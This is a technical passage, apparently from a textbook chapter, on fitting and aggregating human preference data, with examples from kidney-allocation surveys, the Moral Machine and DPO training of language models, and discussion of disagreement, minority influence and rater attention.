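Adaptive selection may also be less useful for training language models. The slides for *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* suggest that well-chosen comparisons can save 80 percent of the cost of human feedback. But in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found almost no benefit when they trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO. Their method chose prompts where the model was most uncertain, then pairs of answers with a large difference in implied reward. Each round took about 20 times as long as random selection, and the resulting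 models won no more comparisons. Oh, Lee and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers are already varied and relevant enough for a random sample to work well.

The method did help one small model, Gemma-2B. With random selection, its scores on general benchmarks fell by about 10 to 12 percentage points on average, because training went badly wrong in some runs. With adaptive selection they barely changed. Other AI models made all the comparisons in this study, so a 20-fold increase in computing time seemed hard to justify. It might be worthwhile for a developer who pays people for every answer, but only if adaptive selection reduces the number of answers needed, which it did not do in these experiments.

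## Combining the choices of people who disagree

Most of the models so far fit one set of scores to everyone's answers and treat disagreement between people as noise.

### What pooling hides

Suppose half of a population ranks three patients for a kidney in the order A, B, C, the other half ranks them C, B, A, and everyone always chooses according to their ranking. Every pair splits 50–50, so the Bradley-Terry model gives all three patients the same score. It would also do so if everyone were indifferent and chose by tossing a coin. Any choice would be fine in that case, but in the divided population, choosing A or C gives half the people their last choice, while B is nobody's last choice. A hospital can't tell from the scores which population it is dealing with, or that B differs from A and C in this way.

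Pooling can also create a cycle that no individual has, as it did with the three people who ranked ABC, BCA and CAB. If a third of a population holds each ranking, majorities of two to one prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the log-odds around the loop add up to 3 × ln 2, or 2.08, instead of zero. A researcher who saw only the totals might conclude that people are confused, but checking each person's three answers separately would correct the mistake.

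However, the cycle condition cannot detect the ABC and CBA camps, because their combined log-odds are all zero and so satisfy it exactly.

### A model for each person

An obvious remedy is to fit a separate model to each person and then combine the models. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, tried this with data from 1.3 million users of the Moral Machine, a website that asks whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. They represented each outcome as a list of attributes and each person's utility as a weighted sum of those attributes. They then averaged the weights across people, as Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) explain in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*. The car would choose the outcome that scores higher on the average weights.

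Averaging fitted weights gives more influence to people who answer more consistently, because weights are measurable only relative to the noise in each person's choices, and less noise means larger weights. If one respondent cares only about age and gets a weight of 4 on it, and another cares only about drinking and gets a weight of 1, the average is 2 on age and 0.5 on drinking. The first respondent has four times as much influence, perhaps just for paying closer attention. Rescaling everyone's weights to the same overall size before averaging solves this.

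Letting models of different people's preferences vote is one way to combine them. A vote uses only the order in which each model ranks the options, so the models' scores don't have to be on the same scale. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) used this approach for a service that transports donated food and has to decide which organisation gets each donation. The people affected built models of their own views, and the models voted on their behalf. The vote used the Borda count, in which each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it.

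Voting can give the same result as pooling. If everyone answers every question without errors, an option's Borda points equal its total wins, and pooled Bradley-Terry scores also rank options by total wins. Both methods therefore tie A, B and C in the divided population. Separate models are useful because they preserve information that other rules need. For example, a rule that avoids giving anyone their last choice can pick B, but only if there is a record that the people who put A first also put C last.

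This remedy needs many answers from each person. The comparisons must vary at least as many attributes as there are weights, and each weight takes several comparisons to estimate because answers are noisy. The kidney survey collected 28 answers per person, which was enough to fit a model with three weights for each of them. A few dozen judgments of a language model's answers are too few to train a separate neural network for each rater. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study of kidney allocation, points out that aggregated preferences can't represent a population if the models of individuals are inaccurate.

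### Groups with their own scores

If individuals answer too few questions, researchers can pool people who are likely to agree. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits a Bradley-Terry model with 24 weights to each country's Moral Machine answers and treats each country as one voter. This approach requires knowing each respondent's group and having many answers per group, but only a few from each person. Pooling still hides disagreement within each country. If every country's vote counts equally, each person in a small country has far more influence than each person in a large one.

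Often nobody knows which groups matter. Expectation-maximization is a way to look for them in the answers, and *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) adapts it to language models. The method starts with a rough guess at each group's preferences and then repeats two steps. It first calculates how likely each person is to belong to each group. It then refits each group's model to everyone's answers, giving more weight to people who probably belong to that group.

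Suppose two groups are equally large and someone has answered three questions. The first group's model gives those answers probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.504. The second group's model gives them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, which multiply to 0.024. The probability that the person belongs to the first group is 0.504 / (0.504 + 0.024), or 95 percent, so their answers count 95 percent towards the first group's model and 5 percent towards the second's. With only the first answer, the probability would have been 73 percent. The method therefore works much better if the data link several answers to the same person.

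Researchers must also decide how many groups to allow. Adding groups always explains more of the answers, until even mistaken answers are treated as separate points of view. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, studies how to balance keeping the number of preferences small against leaving few choices unexplained.

### Mixed logit and the kidney data

Mixed logit does without groups and lets the weights vary continuously from person to person. If β is a person's list of weights and f describes how common each list is, the probability that a randomly chosen person picks A over B is

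∫ σ(β · (x_A − x_B)) f(β) dβ,

where x_A and x_B list the options' attributes. In other words, the model calculates the ordinary logistic probability for every possible list of weights and averages the results.

Freedman used a model of this kind to re-analyse the answers of the 289 kidney respondents. The model assumes that the weights on age, drinking and cancer follow a normal distribution, and fitting it means estimating that distribution's averages, spreads and correlations. Each respondent's likelihood is the product of the probabilities of all 28 answers under one list of weights, averaged over the possible lists. This separates disagreement between respondents from noise in their answers. Someone who favours the older patient once may have slipped, but someone who does so throughout the survey probably has a different weight on age.

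The model needs several answers per person and an assumption about the shape of f. A normal distribution has a single peak, so it can only describe two opposed camps as a wide spread around zero, which implies that many people hardly care.

The pooled scores always put a healthy young light drinker ahead of everyone else, although some respondents disagreed. Freedman's new program instead drew a fresh list of weights whenever a patient and donor joined the exchange, and used it to score the patients who could receive that donor's kidney. The weights represented the preferences of a random member of the surveyed population, not the donor's. As before, the program used the scores only to break ties.

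Freedman simulated five years of matching 50 times for each of three programs. Freedman then compared the programs by each recipient's position in the ranking drawn for their donor, from 1 for the most preferred kind of patient to 8 for the least.

| Program | Average rank of recipients (median over runs) |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 4.06 |
| Pooled scores | 3.66 |
| Sampled preferences | 3.24 |

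All three programs matched about 62 percent of patients. With pooled scores, healthy young light drinkers almost always found a match. With sampled preferences, popular kinds of patient still did better than unpopular ones, but the differences were smaller because the sampled preferences occasionally favoured patients whom most respondents had ranked low.

The improvement in rank is weaker evidence than it looks. The measure scores each donation against the same randomly drawn ranking that the new program used to allocate it, which the other two programs did not use. The new program would therefore have an advantage on this measure even if the fitted distribution described people badly. A fairer test would have compared the allocations with answers from respondents whose data were not used to fit the model.

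Sampling changes who gets a kidney, but whether that is an improvement depends on what one wants. It gives unpopular opinions some influence. It can also give two identical patients different priority because the computer drew different weights, which some people would find hard to accept in a hospital.

### What answers can reveal about disagreement

All these remedies fail if the data lack the information they need. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, analyse a single question that splits people 50–50 and show that very different populations could be behind it. Here are three of them:

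| Population | Two different people disagree | One person, asked twice, disagrees with themselves | Would say "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks a side, but at random | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two firm camps of equal size | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, but the survey forces a choice | 50% | 50% | 100% |

If each person must choose and is asked only once, the results look the same in all three populations. Repeating the question to the same people identifies the groups with firm opposing preferences, and adding a "no preference" option identifies the people who would otherwise have had to pick a side without having a preference.

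Saravanan and colleagues also give a measure of lasting disagreement:

τ = 2 × (rate at which different people disagree − rate at which one person disagrees with themselves).

τ measures how much lasting disagreement there is but not how it is distributed. For example, τ is 0.64 if different people disagree with each other 50 percent of the time and the same person, asked twice, gives different answers 18 percent of the time. Those rates could come from two equal camps whose members choose their own side 90 percent of the time, or from a population in which 64 percent have firm views, evenly split, and the rest choose at random.

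The formula assumes that people's first answer doesn't influence their second. If they remember their first answer and repeat it to look consistent, a random choice will look like a firm preference and the estimate of τ will be too high. Researchers can reduce this problem by spacing the repeats, and they don't need to repeat every question for everyone. In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, adding a modest number of repeated and "no preference" answers to 512 single answers per question was enough to distinguish populations that looked the same from single answers alone.

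The same difficulty affects attribute-based utilities. Chidambaram and colleagues prove it with a short counterexample. Let half the population have weights β and the other half exactly the opposite weights, −β. Since σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, the average probability of choosing the first option is

½σ(β · d) + ½σ(−β · d) = ½

for any difference d between the options. Every question splits evenly, whether β is large, small or zero. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves a related result: without information about who gave which answer, a broad class of estimators can't recover how much people differ in their utility gap between two answers.

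Asking people to pick the best of three options helps. Suppose the patients are 30, 50 and 70 years old. For half the respondents, utility falls by the same amount with each 20 years of age, and for the other half it rises by that amount. Every pair splits 50–50, but the choices from all three patients depend on how strongly people feel:

| Change in utility per 20 years | Choose the 30-year-old | Choose the 50-year-old | Choose the 70-year-old |
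|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| 2 | 44% | 12% | 44% |

The stronger their views, the more often people in both camps pass over the 50-year-old. The general result comes from economics, where Fox and colleagues proved in 2012 that one choice per person from three or more options can identify the whole distribution of weights in a mixed logit model. Their theorem requires options that vary enough in every attribute, a distribution without extreme tails, and no connection between a person's weights and the options they see. The last condition rules out data from people who choose their own questions, as chatbot users do.

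Three-way choices are necessary only if each person answers once, although Chidambaram and colleagues' subtitle refers to "the necessity of ternary preferences". In the example with a utility change of 2, if each respondent compared two pairs of patients, with a 20-year age difference within each pair, 79 percent would favour the younger patient both times or the older patient both times, compared with 50 percent if nobody cared about age. Two pairwise answers from the same person are therefore enough to reveal these camps. Chidambaram and colleagues also show that many varied comparisons per person can identify that person's weights, but they consider this impractical because the number of comparisons must grow with the number of attributes, and reward models have thousands.

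The theorems describe what unlimited data would reveal, but the gains on real data can be small. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that best-of-three choices reveal how people's utilities for different options are correlated. They also tested how well models could predict a person's choice between two items from that person's ranking of four others. On artificial data with strong correlations, a model fitted to best-of-three choices was right 79 percent of the time, while one fitted to pairs did no better than chance. On a survey in which people ranked ten kinds of sushi, the best-of-three model was right 68 percent of the time and the pairs model 65 percent, while an ordinary logistic model that ignores correlations reached 66 percent.

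Even so, the correlations changed which two-item menu was best. The best pair under the logistic model was fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which appeal to much the same people. Under the best-of-three model, sea urchin replaced the fatty tuna. Sea urchin is divisive, but people who dislike tuna tend to enjoy it, and more people then found their favourite on the menu. The correlations don't help a designer who has to choose only one item, because fatty tuna is the best single item under both models.

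### Disagreement in training language models

Chidambaram and colleagues tested their grouping method, EM-DPO, on simulated raters. In one experiment, two of three personality types had exactly opposite weights, and each rater made one choice. With pairwise choices, the best model for each opposed type predicted that type's preferences correctly 52 percent of the time for one and 55 percent for the other. With choices from three options, both figures rose to 58 percent. Models trained separately on data with the true types labelled reached 76 and 77 percent, so three-way choices closed only a small part of the gap.

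Another experiment used opinion polls to simulate raters from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, and gave each simulated rater 32 questions. Across the four countries, the grouping method averaged 73.5 percent accuracy and ordinary DPO averaged 73.0 percent. The grouping method did better than DPO for Britain and Pakistan and worse for Indonesia and Mexico. The average difference may be small because the countries agreed on most of the questions.

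Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, apply mixed logit in a simpler way. DPO uses the same β, which sets how sharply choices respond to a difference in implied reward, for every comparison. MixDPO gives β a probability distribution and averages over it:

−log E_β[σ(β × Δr)].

Here Δr is the difference between the chosen and rejected answers, before multiplying by β. Training adjusts the distribution of β together with the language model. Imai and colleagues tried a log-normal distribution, which added about 2 percent to the training time, and a gamma distribution, which added about 10 percent.

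The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat those of the same model before preference training, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. PRISM contains judgments from over 1,500 people and was designed to capture differences in values. Anthropic HH comes from a narrower group of raters and covers helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Data and model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
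| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Anthropic HH, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic HH, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The 11-point gain on PRISM is large, but it occurred with one small model that DPO had barely improved. With Llama, the gain was about 3 points and not statistically significant. The gamma version lost 11 and 17 points on Anthropic HH, although Imai and colleagues argue that the method falls back to a fixed β when raters agree, which should make it harmless on such data.

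It is also unclear whether MixDPO captures differences between people. The loss does not link a rater's choices to each other, so averaging over β only replaces the logistic function with another S-shaped curve that flattens out more slowly. If β is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.8, a rater chooses an option that scores 4 lower than the alternative with a probability of 16 percent, compared with 2 percent when β is always 1. Surprising answers then affect training less, which could help even if every rater had the same preferences.

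MixDPO also cannot represent raters with opposite preferences. Because β is always positive, raters in the model can differ in how strongly they prefer the better answer, but not in which answer is better. Imai and colleagues acknowledge this. If half the raters want blunt answers and half want gentle ones, MixDPO will treat the two as equally good, just as ordinary DPO does.

### What averaging does to a minority

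Even with a perfect model of every person, designers must still decide whose preferences prevail when people disagree. Feffer and colleagues examined what happens when designers average everyone's weights. They assumed two groups, with identical preferences within each group, and scaled every list of weights to the same overall size.

Suppose 70 percent of people care only about a patient's age and 30 percent only about drinking. One might expect the minority to win 30 percent of the cases in which the groups disagree. To find the actual share, picture each list of weights as an arrow. The angle θ between the two arrows measures how much the groups disagree, and here it is 90 degrees. If cases vary equally in every direction, the groups disagree in θ/180 of them. The average arrow lies at an angle φ from the majority's, where

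tan φ = α sin θ / (1 − α + α cos θ)

and α is the minority's share of the population. The minority wins φ/θ of the disputes. For a minority of 30 percent, this gives:

| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

The minority always gets less than its share, and the shortfall is largest when the two groups disagree most. At 180 degrees, the groups have opposite weights, so including the minority shortens the average weight vector without changing its direction. Averaging the weights can therefore produce the same decisions the majority would have made alone.

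Averaging also rewards dishonesty. In the 90-degree example, the majority can pretend to favour heavy drinkers by reporting a weight of 0.90 on youth and −0.43 on light drinking. The average with the minority's honest report is then 0.63 on youth and 0 on drinking, so the majority wins every dispute. The minority can't improve its position by lying in return. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any stable outcome, meaning one where neither group wants to change its report. If the groups are similar in size and nearly opposite in their views, there may be no stable outcome.

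How far this applies to real surveys is debatable. A single respondent among a million has almost no influence on the average and little reason to work out the best lie. Feffer and colleagues argue that the groups don't need to conspire, but they still assume that people know the average and the sizes of the groups. The risk is more serious for a committee of hospitals or companies, which has few members, all well informed and with a lot at stake. The loss of influence shown in the table, by contrast, happens even when everyone answers honestly.

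### Other rules and their costs

Later work has looked for rules that treat minorities proportionally. With two groups, a simple rule is to turn the majority's arrow 30 percent of the way towards the minority's, instead of averaging the two. At 90 degrees, φ is then 27 degrees and the minority wins exactly 30 percent of the disputes. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) shows more generally that a single fixed set of weights can achieve a form of proportionality over many decisions. This requires enough data from each person to learn their weights precisely. It also doesn't remove the incentive to lie. In the two-group case, if the majority reports an arrow about 39 degrees further from the minority's than its true one, the result matches the majority's true preferences.

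Designers can also drop the fixed weights and give more influence to people who have lost earlier decisions. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tested proportional rules on models of each country's Moral Machine answers. It compared them with approval voting, where the option with the most supporters wins, and with one model fitted to all the data. The single model performed much like approval voting, which suggests that ordinary pooling also favours the majority. Taking turns works for a stream of small decisions, but a patient who doesn't get a kidney gains nothing if a later decision follows someone else's values.

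Feffer and colleagues consider two rules that discourage lying. The first takes the median of people's weights on each attribute. In their two-group setting, nobody gains by lying under this rule, but the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. The second picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. This gives each group its proportional share and removes any reason to lie, but it leaves serious decisions to chance. Freedman's kidney program works similarly, but it draws from a fitted distribution instead of picking an actual respondent.

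Another option is to protect whichever group does worst. For each group, Chidambaram and colleagues calculate the regret, which is how much lower the group rates a shared language model than one trained for that group alone. They train the shared model to reduce the largest regret. In the experiment with four countries, this lowered the largest regret from 3.18 under ordinary DPO to 1.73. The rule ignores group size, so a tiny group with extreme preferences can pull the result away from what nearly everyone else wants. It also compares utilities between groups, which choices alone don't justify, because a group that answers more consistently appears to have more to lose.

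Rules that add utilities and rules that multiply them can favour different policies. Suppose one policy gives two groups utilities of 9 and 1, and another gives them 5 and 4. The first has the larger sum, 10 against 9, but the second has the larger product, 20 against 9. The multiplying rule, called the Nash product, favours policies that leave no group with almost nothing. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) found that the two rules disagreed in only 89 (0.7 percent) of 12,600 cases built from Moral Machine data. The choice between them may therefore matter less often than the choice between pooling and proportional rules, although it still matters to the people affected when they disagree.

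None of these rules gives people a chance to persuade each other. Feffer and colleagues say that a better formula will not resolve conflicting values, and that participants may also need ways to debate and reconcile them. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* likewise suggests combining interviews with citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public discuss an issue before making recommendations. Discussion could help the ABC and CBA camps where more survey questions would not, because their members might discover that they can all accept B.

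## Where human choices depart from the models

Fitting a separate model to each person deals with disagreement between people, but each model still assumes that the person has settled utilities, considers every attribute, notices what matters and has a preference between the two options. Much of the evidence on these assumptions comes from comparisons of kidney patients similar to those Freedman and colleagues used.

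### The same question on another day

Most preference surveys include each question only once, so they don't measure whether respondents would answer the same way later. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions of 60 questions each over two weeks. Six comparisons appeared in every session, with the patients' sides and the order of the attributes shuffled to make them harder to recognise. The researchers meant three of the six to be easy and three to divide people. They recruited 30 people for a first study and 82 for a second, but analysed only the 19 and 52 who answered at least 300 of the 600 questions.

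Response stability was the share of a person's answers that went to the patient they chose more often. In the second study, it averaged at least 99 percent for the easy comparisons and 86 to 88 percent for the divisive ones. In the first study, only one comparison really divided people, and stability there was 90 percent. According to the paper's abstract, people changed their answers to divisive comparisons 10 to 18 percent of the time, but the published averages imply 10 to 14 percent.

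This measure makes people look more consistent than they are, because it can't fall below 50 percent. Someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59 percent on average. Based on the published averages and spreads, two answers by the same person to the same divisive comparison would agree about 80 percent of the time.

A random utility model can explain this pattern. In such a model, a person chooses one patient 99 percent of the time when the utility gap is 4.6, and 86 percent of the time when it is 1.8, so noise that rarely changes the answer in an easy case will often change it in a close one. Carelessness is a less likely explanation, because people took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice (a median of 8 seconds, versus 6 for the others). Boerstler and colleagues also found that people were more stable when their fitted weights implied a larger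 utility gap between the two patients. That result is partly an artifact of how the weights were fitted. The repeated comparisons supplied about a fifth of the answers used, so anyone who wavered on them would tend to get weights that implied a small gap between those patients.

Wavering accounts for only part of the disagreement between people. Answers to one comparison in the second study split 53 to 47. Saravanan and colleagues' measure of lasting disagreement is about 0.6 for this comparison, on a scale where 0 means everyone picks at random and 1 means there are two firm camps of equal size.

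The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session and used it to predict the choice between every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person from different sessions agreed on only about 80 percent of pairs. This finding is harder to reconcile with random utility, because a random utility model draws new noise for every answer but keeps the weights fixed. If the weights also change between sessions, there is no single utility function for the survey to find, and a program built from one session's answers will favour different patients from a program built from another's.

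The 80 percent agreement doesn't prove that people changed how they decide. When the researchers simulated people who applied a fixed rule without mistakes, models from different sessions agreed on 88 or 89 percent of pairs. More than half of the disagreement therefore appears even with perfect consistency, because one session provides so few answers. Boerstler and colleagues attribute the rest to people changing their approach, but real people with fixed weights also make errors, which would make the fitted models differ more. A simulated person with fixed weights and a realistic amount of noise would have been a fairer baseline.

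Interviews give more direct evidence that people change their minds. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, four of 20 participants started to explain whether an attribute mattered and revised their opinion partway through. One first said that a patient's working hours after the transplant shouldn't count, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life.

Researchers can measure stability with little extra effort by repeating a few comparisons, and the timing of the repeats can help show why answers change. If every answer has fresh noise, two answers to the same comparison will disagree as often within a session as a week apart. If opinions drift, the answers a week apart will disagree more. Researchers should swap the patients' sides in only some of the repeats, because someone who always picks the left-hand patient when unsure will seem to change their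 mind whenever the sides are swapped and seem perfectly stable otherwise.

### Shortcuts and thresholds

The same interviews show that people's own accounts of their decisions are far from a weighted sum. Participants chose between patients in three comparisons and explained their reasons. Boerstler's participants had often changed their answers on two of these comparisons.

Half of the 20 people transformed some attribute before using it. Three considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, and one of them explained that they could not weigh one child losing a parent against two children losing one. Four counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Seven ignored differences they considered small.

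When the attributes favoured different patients, eight people decided by a single attribute. In one comparison, one of them picked the patient who would gain more years of life and another picked the patient who had waited longest. Four others counted points. One of them gave patient A three points, for dependents, years of life and a normal weight, and patient B two, for working hours and time on the waiting list. For some people, the importance of an attribute also depended on the rest of the case. Two said that dependent children mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young.

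A weighted sum can cope with some of this. Counting points is a weighted sum once each attribute has become a yes or a no, and extra terms can represent an attribute that matters only for young patients. Ignoring small differences is a more serious problem. One participant put years of life first and looked at dependents only if the years were close. Suppose "close" means within four years, and there are three patients:

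- X would gain 20 years and has no dependents.
- Y would gain 17 years and has one dependent.
- Z would gain 14 years and has two dependents.

X and Y are close, so Y wins on dependents. Y and Z are close, so Z wins on dependents. But X and Z are six years apart, so X wins. The person has followed a sensible rule without mistakes, yet the choices form a cycle. No set of utilities can reproduce them, however many attributes or extra terms it includes.

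People's explanations are imperfect evidence, because people may be justifying a choice they made for other reasons. When the interviewers described five strategies, many participants said that assigning weights and adding them up was closest to their own, although none could give exact weights. To look for the effect of ignored differences in the answers themselves, researchers can include loops like X, Y and Z and check each person's choices separately. A loop that the same person repeats in a later session is unlikely to be a mistake.

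### Editing attributes before comparing patients

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) build thresholds into a two-stage model in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*. In this model, a person first edits each attribute, for example by turning the number of dependents into a yes or a no, and then compares the two patients on the edited attributes.

The editing matters, for example, if someone gives a patient 2 points for having any dependents and 1 point for having waited more than six years, and chooses the patient with more points.

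| Comparison | Patient A | Patient B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 dependent, waited 1 year (2 points) | No dependents, waited 7 years (1 point) | A |
| 2 | 2 dependents, waited 1 year (2 points) | 1 dependent, waited 7 years (3 points) | B |

A model with a weight d on each dependent and a weight t on each year of waiting cannot reproduce both choices. In both comparisons, A has one more dependent and B has waited six years longer, so the first choice requires d > 6t and the second requires d < 6t. The two-stage model reproduces both choices because the edited attributes differ between the two comparisons.

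Cousins and colleagues derive the model from five axioms about the probability of choosing one option over another:

- The order in which the two options appear makes no difference.
- The probabilities for A against B and for B against C determine the probability for A against C, and small changes in the first two never make the third jump.
- For any option and any probability between 0 and 1, there is another option that it would beat with exactly that probability.
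- If two attributes change at once, the effect can be worked out from the effect of changing each one alone.
- A weaker version of the fourth axiom makes an exception for certain context attributes, which can affect how a person edits the others.

The first three axioms imply that each option has a single utility and that the probability of choosing one option over another is an S-shaped function of the difference between their utilities. Adding the fourth axiom makes each utility a sum of attributes that are edited separately. If the fifth replaces the fourth, the editing can also depend on context, such as the patient's age. The ordinary weighted sum is the special case in which editing only multiplies each attribute by a constant.

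The researchers describe their axioms as weaker than the classical ones. They are weaker in how they let attributes combine, but the first three still rule out circular choices. The model can represent someone who treats one dependent and two dependents alike. It cannot represent someone who ignores small differences between patients, because it edits each patient separately.

The model was tested on answers from 55 of Boerstler's participants and from five simulated people who followed rules from the interviews. A separate version was fitted to 70 percent of each person's answers and tested on the rest.

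| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

On real people's choices, the two-stage model is at most one percentage point more accurate than logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum. All the models may be close to the highest accuracy possible, since no model can reliably predict an answer that the respondent would change the next day. Held-out accuracy is also a poor test of whether people use thresholds. Someone who cares only whether a patient has dependents will choose equally often between a patient with one dependent and a patient with two. A weighted sum predicts that they will favour the patient with two, and it will be right half the time, which is the best any model could do.

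The main argument for the two-stage model is therefore what it can show about how people decide. In its model of one participant's choices, having one dependent rather than none mattered much more than having two rather than one, and years of life counted only if the patient had no dependents. The model's accuracy for this person was 78 percent, against 76 percent for logistic regression, so the participant may not have decided this way.

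Researchers can test for a threshold without fitting a flexible model by asking people to choose between a patient with no dependents and a patient with one, and then between a patient with one and a patient with two, with everything else equal. If a weighted sum describes people's choices correctly, the share who choose the patient with more dependents will be the same in both comparisons.

### Differences that people don't notice

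People can weigh everything they see and still miss something important. A rater comparing two fluent answers from a language model may not notice a factual error in one of them. Raters will then split almost evenly, and the Bradley-Terry model will give the answers almost equal scores. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close from comparisons that are hard because the difference is hidden.

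Xing's model says that the log-odds of choosing A over B are

η + β × Δ,

where Δ is how much better A is than B according to a rater who has considered everything relevant. β is the attention that the comparison receives, and η is a default, such as a habit of choosing the longer answer or the one on the left. If attention is the same for every comparison and there are no defaults, the fitted rewards are the true ones multiplied by a constant. The trouble starts when some differences are easier to see than others.

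Suppose A is the best of three answers, B is second and C is worst because of an error. B and C have the same layout, so the error stands out when they appear side by side. A has a different layout, which makes it hard to compare with either. Raters make 100 comparisons of each pair:

| Pair | Wins for the better answer | Wins for the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 | 40 |
| A against C | 60 | 40 |
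| B against C | 88 | 12 |

The majority is right every time. But with equal numbers of comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model ranks options by total wins, so it puts B first with 128 wins to A's 120. More comparisons of the same kind would only make the researchers more confident in the wrong ranking.

Xing proves that comparisons alone can't separate rewards from attention and defaults, so a developer can't correct for this by estimating all three from the comparisons. Suppose A beats B 60 percent of the time, which makes the log-odds 0.41. A could be better by 0.41 with full attention and no default, better by 4.1 with a tenth of the attention and no default, or worse by 1 with full attention and a default of 1.41 in its favour. With suitable defaults, any set of rewards fits the data perfectly. If there are no defaults, the majorities at least show which answer in each pair is better, so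 a fitted ranking that contradicts a clear majority deserves a closer look.

Low attention also increases the number of answers needed to tell which of two options is better. That number grows with 1/β², so a tenth of the attention means about a hundred times as many answers.

There is still little evidence of such cycles in practice. Xing looked for them in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two language models. About 4.2 percent of the variation in the log-odds was cyclic, so no set of scores could reproduce it. Chance alone would produce about 2.5 percent on average, and would produce 4.2 percent or more less than one time in a hundred. However, the result was no longer clear when ties counted as half a win for each side. Xing acknowledges that the cycles could also come from pooling voters who disagree.

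Biased choices can still satisfy the cycle condition. If raters give every answer a bonus for its length, the bonus acts exactly like part of the reward, so the log-odds around every loop still add up to zero. The fitted model will then count length as quality.

Response times might help estimate how much two options differ. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference, but people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. In that experiment, though, comparisons were hard because the differences were small. The results don't show that response times can identify a hidden difference, and a rater who overlooks an error may well answer quickly.

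Developers can test for hidden differences by giving a sample of the comparisons that split raters almost evenly to people who have more time, more expertise or a fact-checking tool. The split should stay near 50–50 if the answers are close, but if it moves to, say, 80–20, the original raters missed something.

Defaults that depend on position are easier to find, because swapping the order of the options reveals them. This check is just as necessary for language models that act as judges. When Dickerson and colleagues described patient B before patient A, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its preferred patient in five of 14 comparisons, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro never changed theirs. Swapping the order doesn't reveal a preference for longer answers, because the same answer is longer in either order. To detect that preference, developers need pairs in which the longer answer is known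 to be worse.

### Having no preference to report

A forced choice records a preference even when the person has none, or has one but doesn't want to act on it. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave two groups 15 kidney comparisons. One group of 60 people had to choose a patient. The other group, of 62, could also choose to let a coin flip decide, and did so in 275 of 930 answers (30 percent).

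Researchers who receive such answers usually either discard them or count them as half a vote for each patient. The experiment shows that neither method recovers what people say when they have to choose:

| Group and method | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Forced to choose | 83% |
| Coin flip allowed, coin flips discarded | 89% |
| Coin flip allowed, half a vote each | 77% |

Assuming the two groups were otherwise alike, the people who chose the coin would have picked the more popular patient about 71 percent of the time if forced to choose. They leaned towards one patient but didn't think this should settle who got the kidney.

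In an example from McElfresh and colleagues, two patients are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the lighter drinker. When they could flip a coin instead, most did. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the forced choices would show a large utility gap between the patients, because people chose so consistently. They could all see the difference, but most of them considered it too small to decide who gets a kidney.

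A model with a third answer, flipping a coin, can represent this. In the simplest version, choosing A has a score of u_A − u_B, choosing B has a score of u_B − u_A, and flipping the coin has a fixed score λ. The model adds independent Gumbel noise to each score, and the person gives the answer with the highest total. Suppose A's utility is 1.1 higher than B's and λ is 1.5. The person flips the coin 57 percent of the time, chooses A 38 percent of the time and chooses B 4 percent of the time. Without the coin option, the person might follow their leaning and choose A 90 percent of the time, or they might pick at random whenever they would have flipped the coin and choose A only 67 percent of the time.

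Like the models with ties that Bradley described, this version assumes that people hesitate when two patients are close in utility. But people may also hesitate because both patients seem too deserving to turn away, because neither seems deserving enough, or because each is better in some way. The researchers wrote a model for each reason and compared the models using 132 new participants, who each judged 40 random pairs with the coin available. They left out 26 people who never used the coin.

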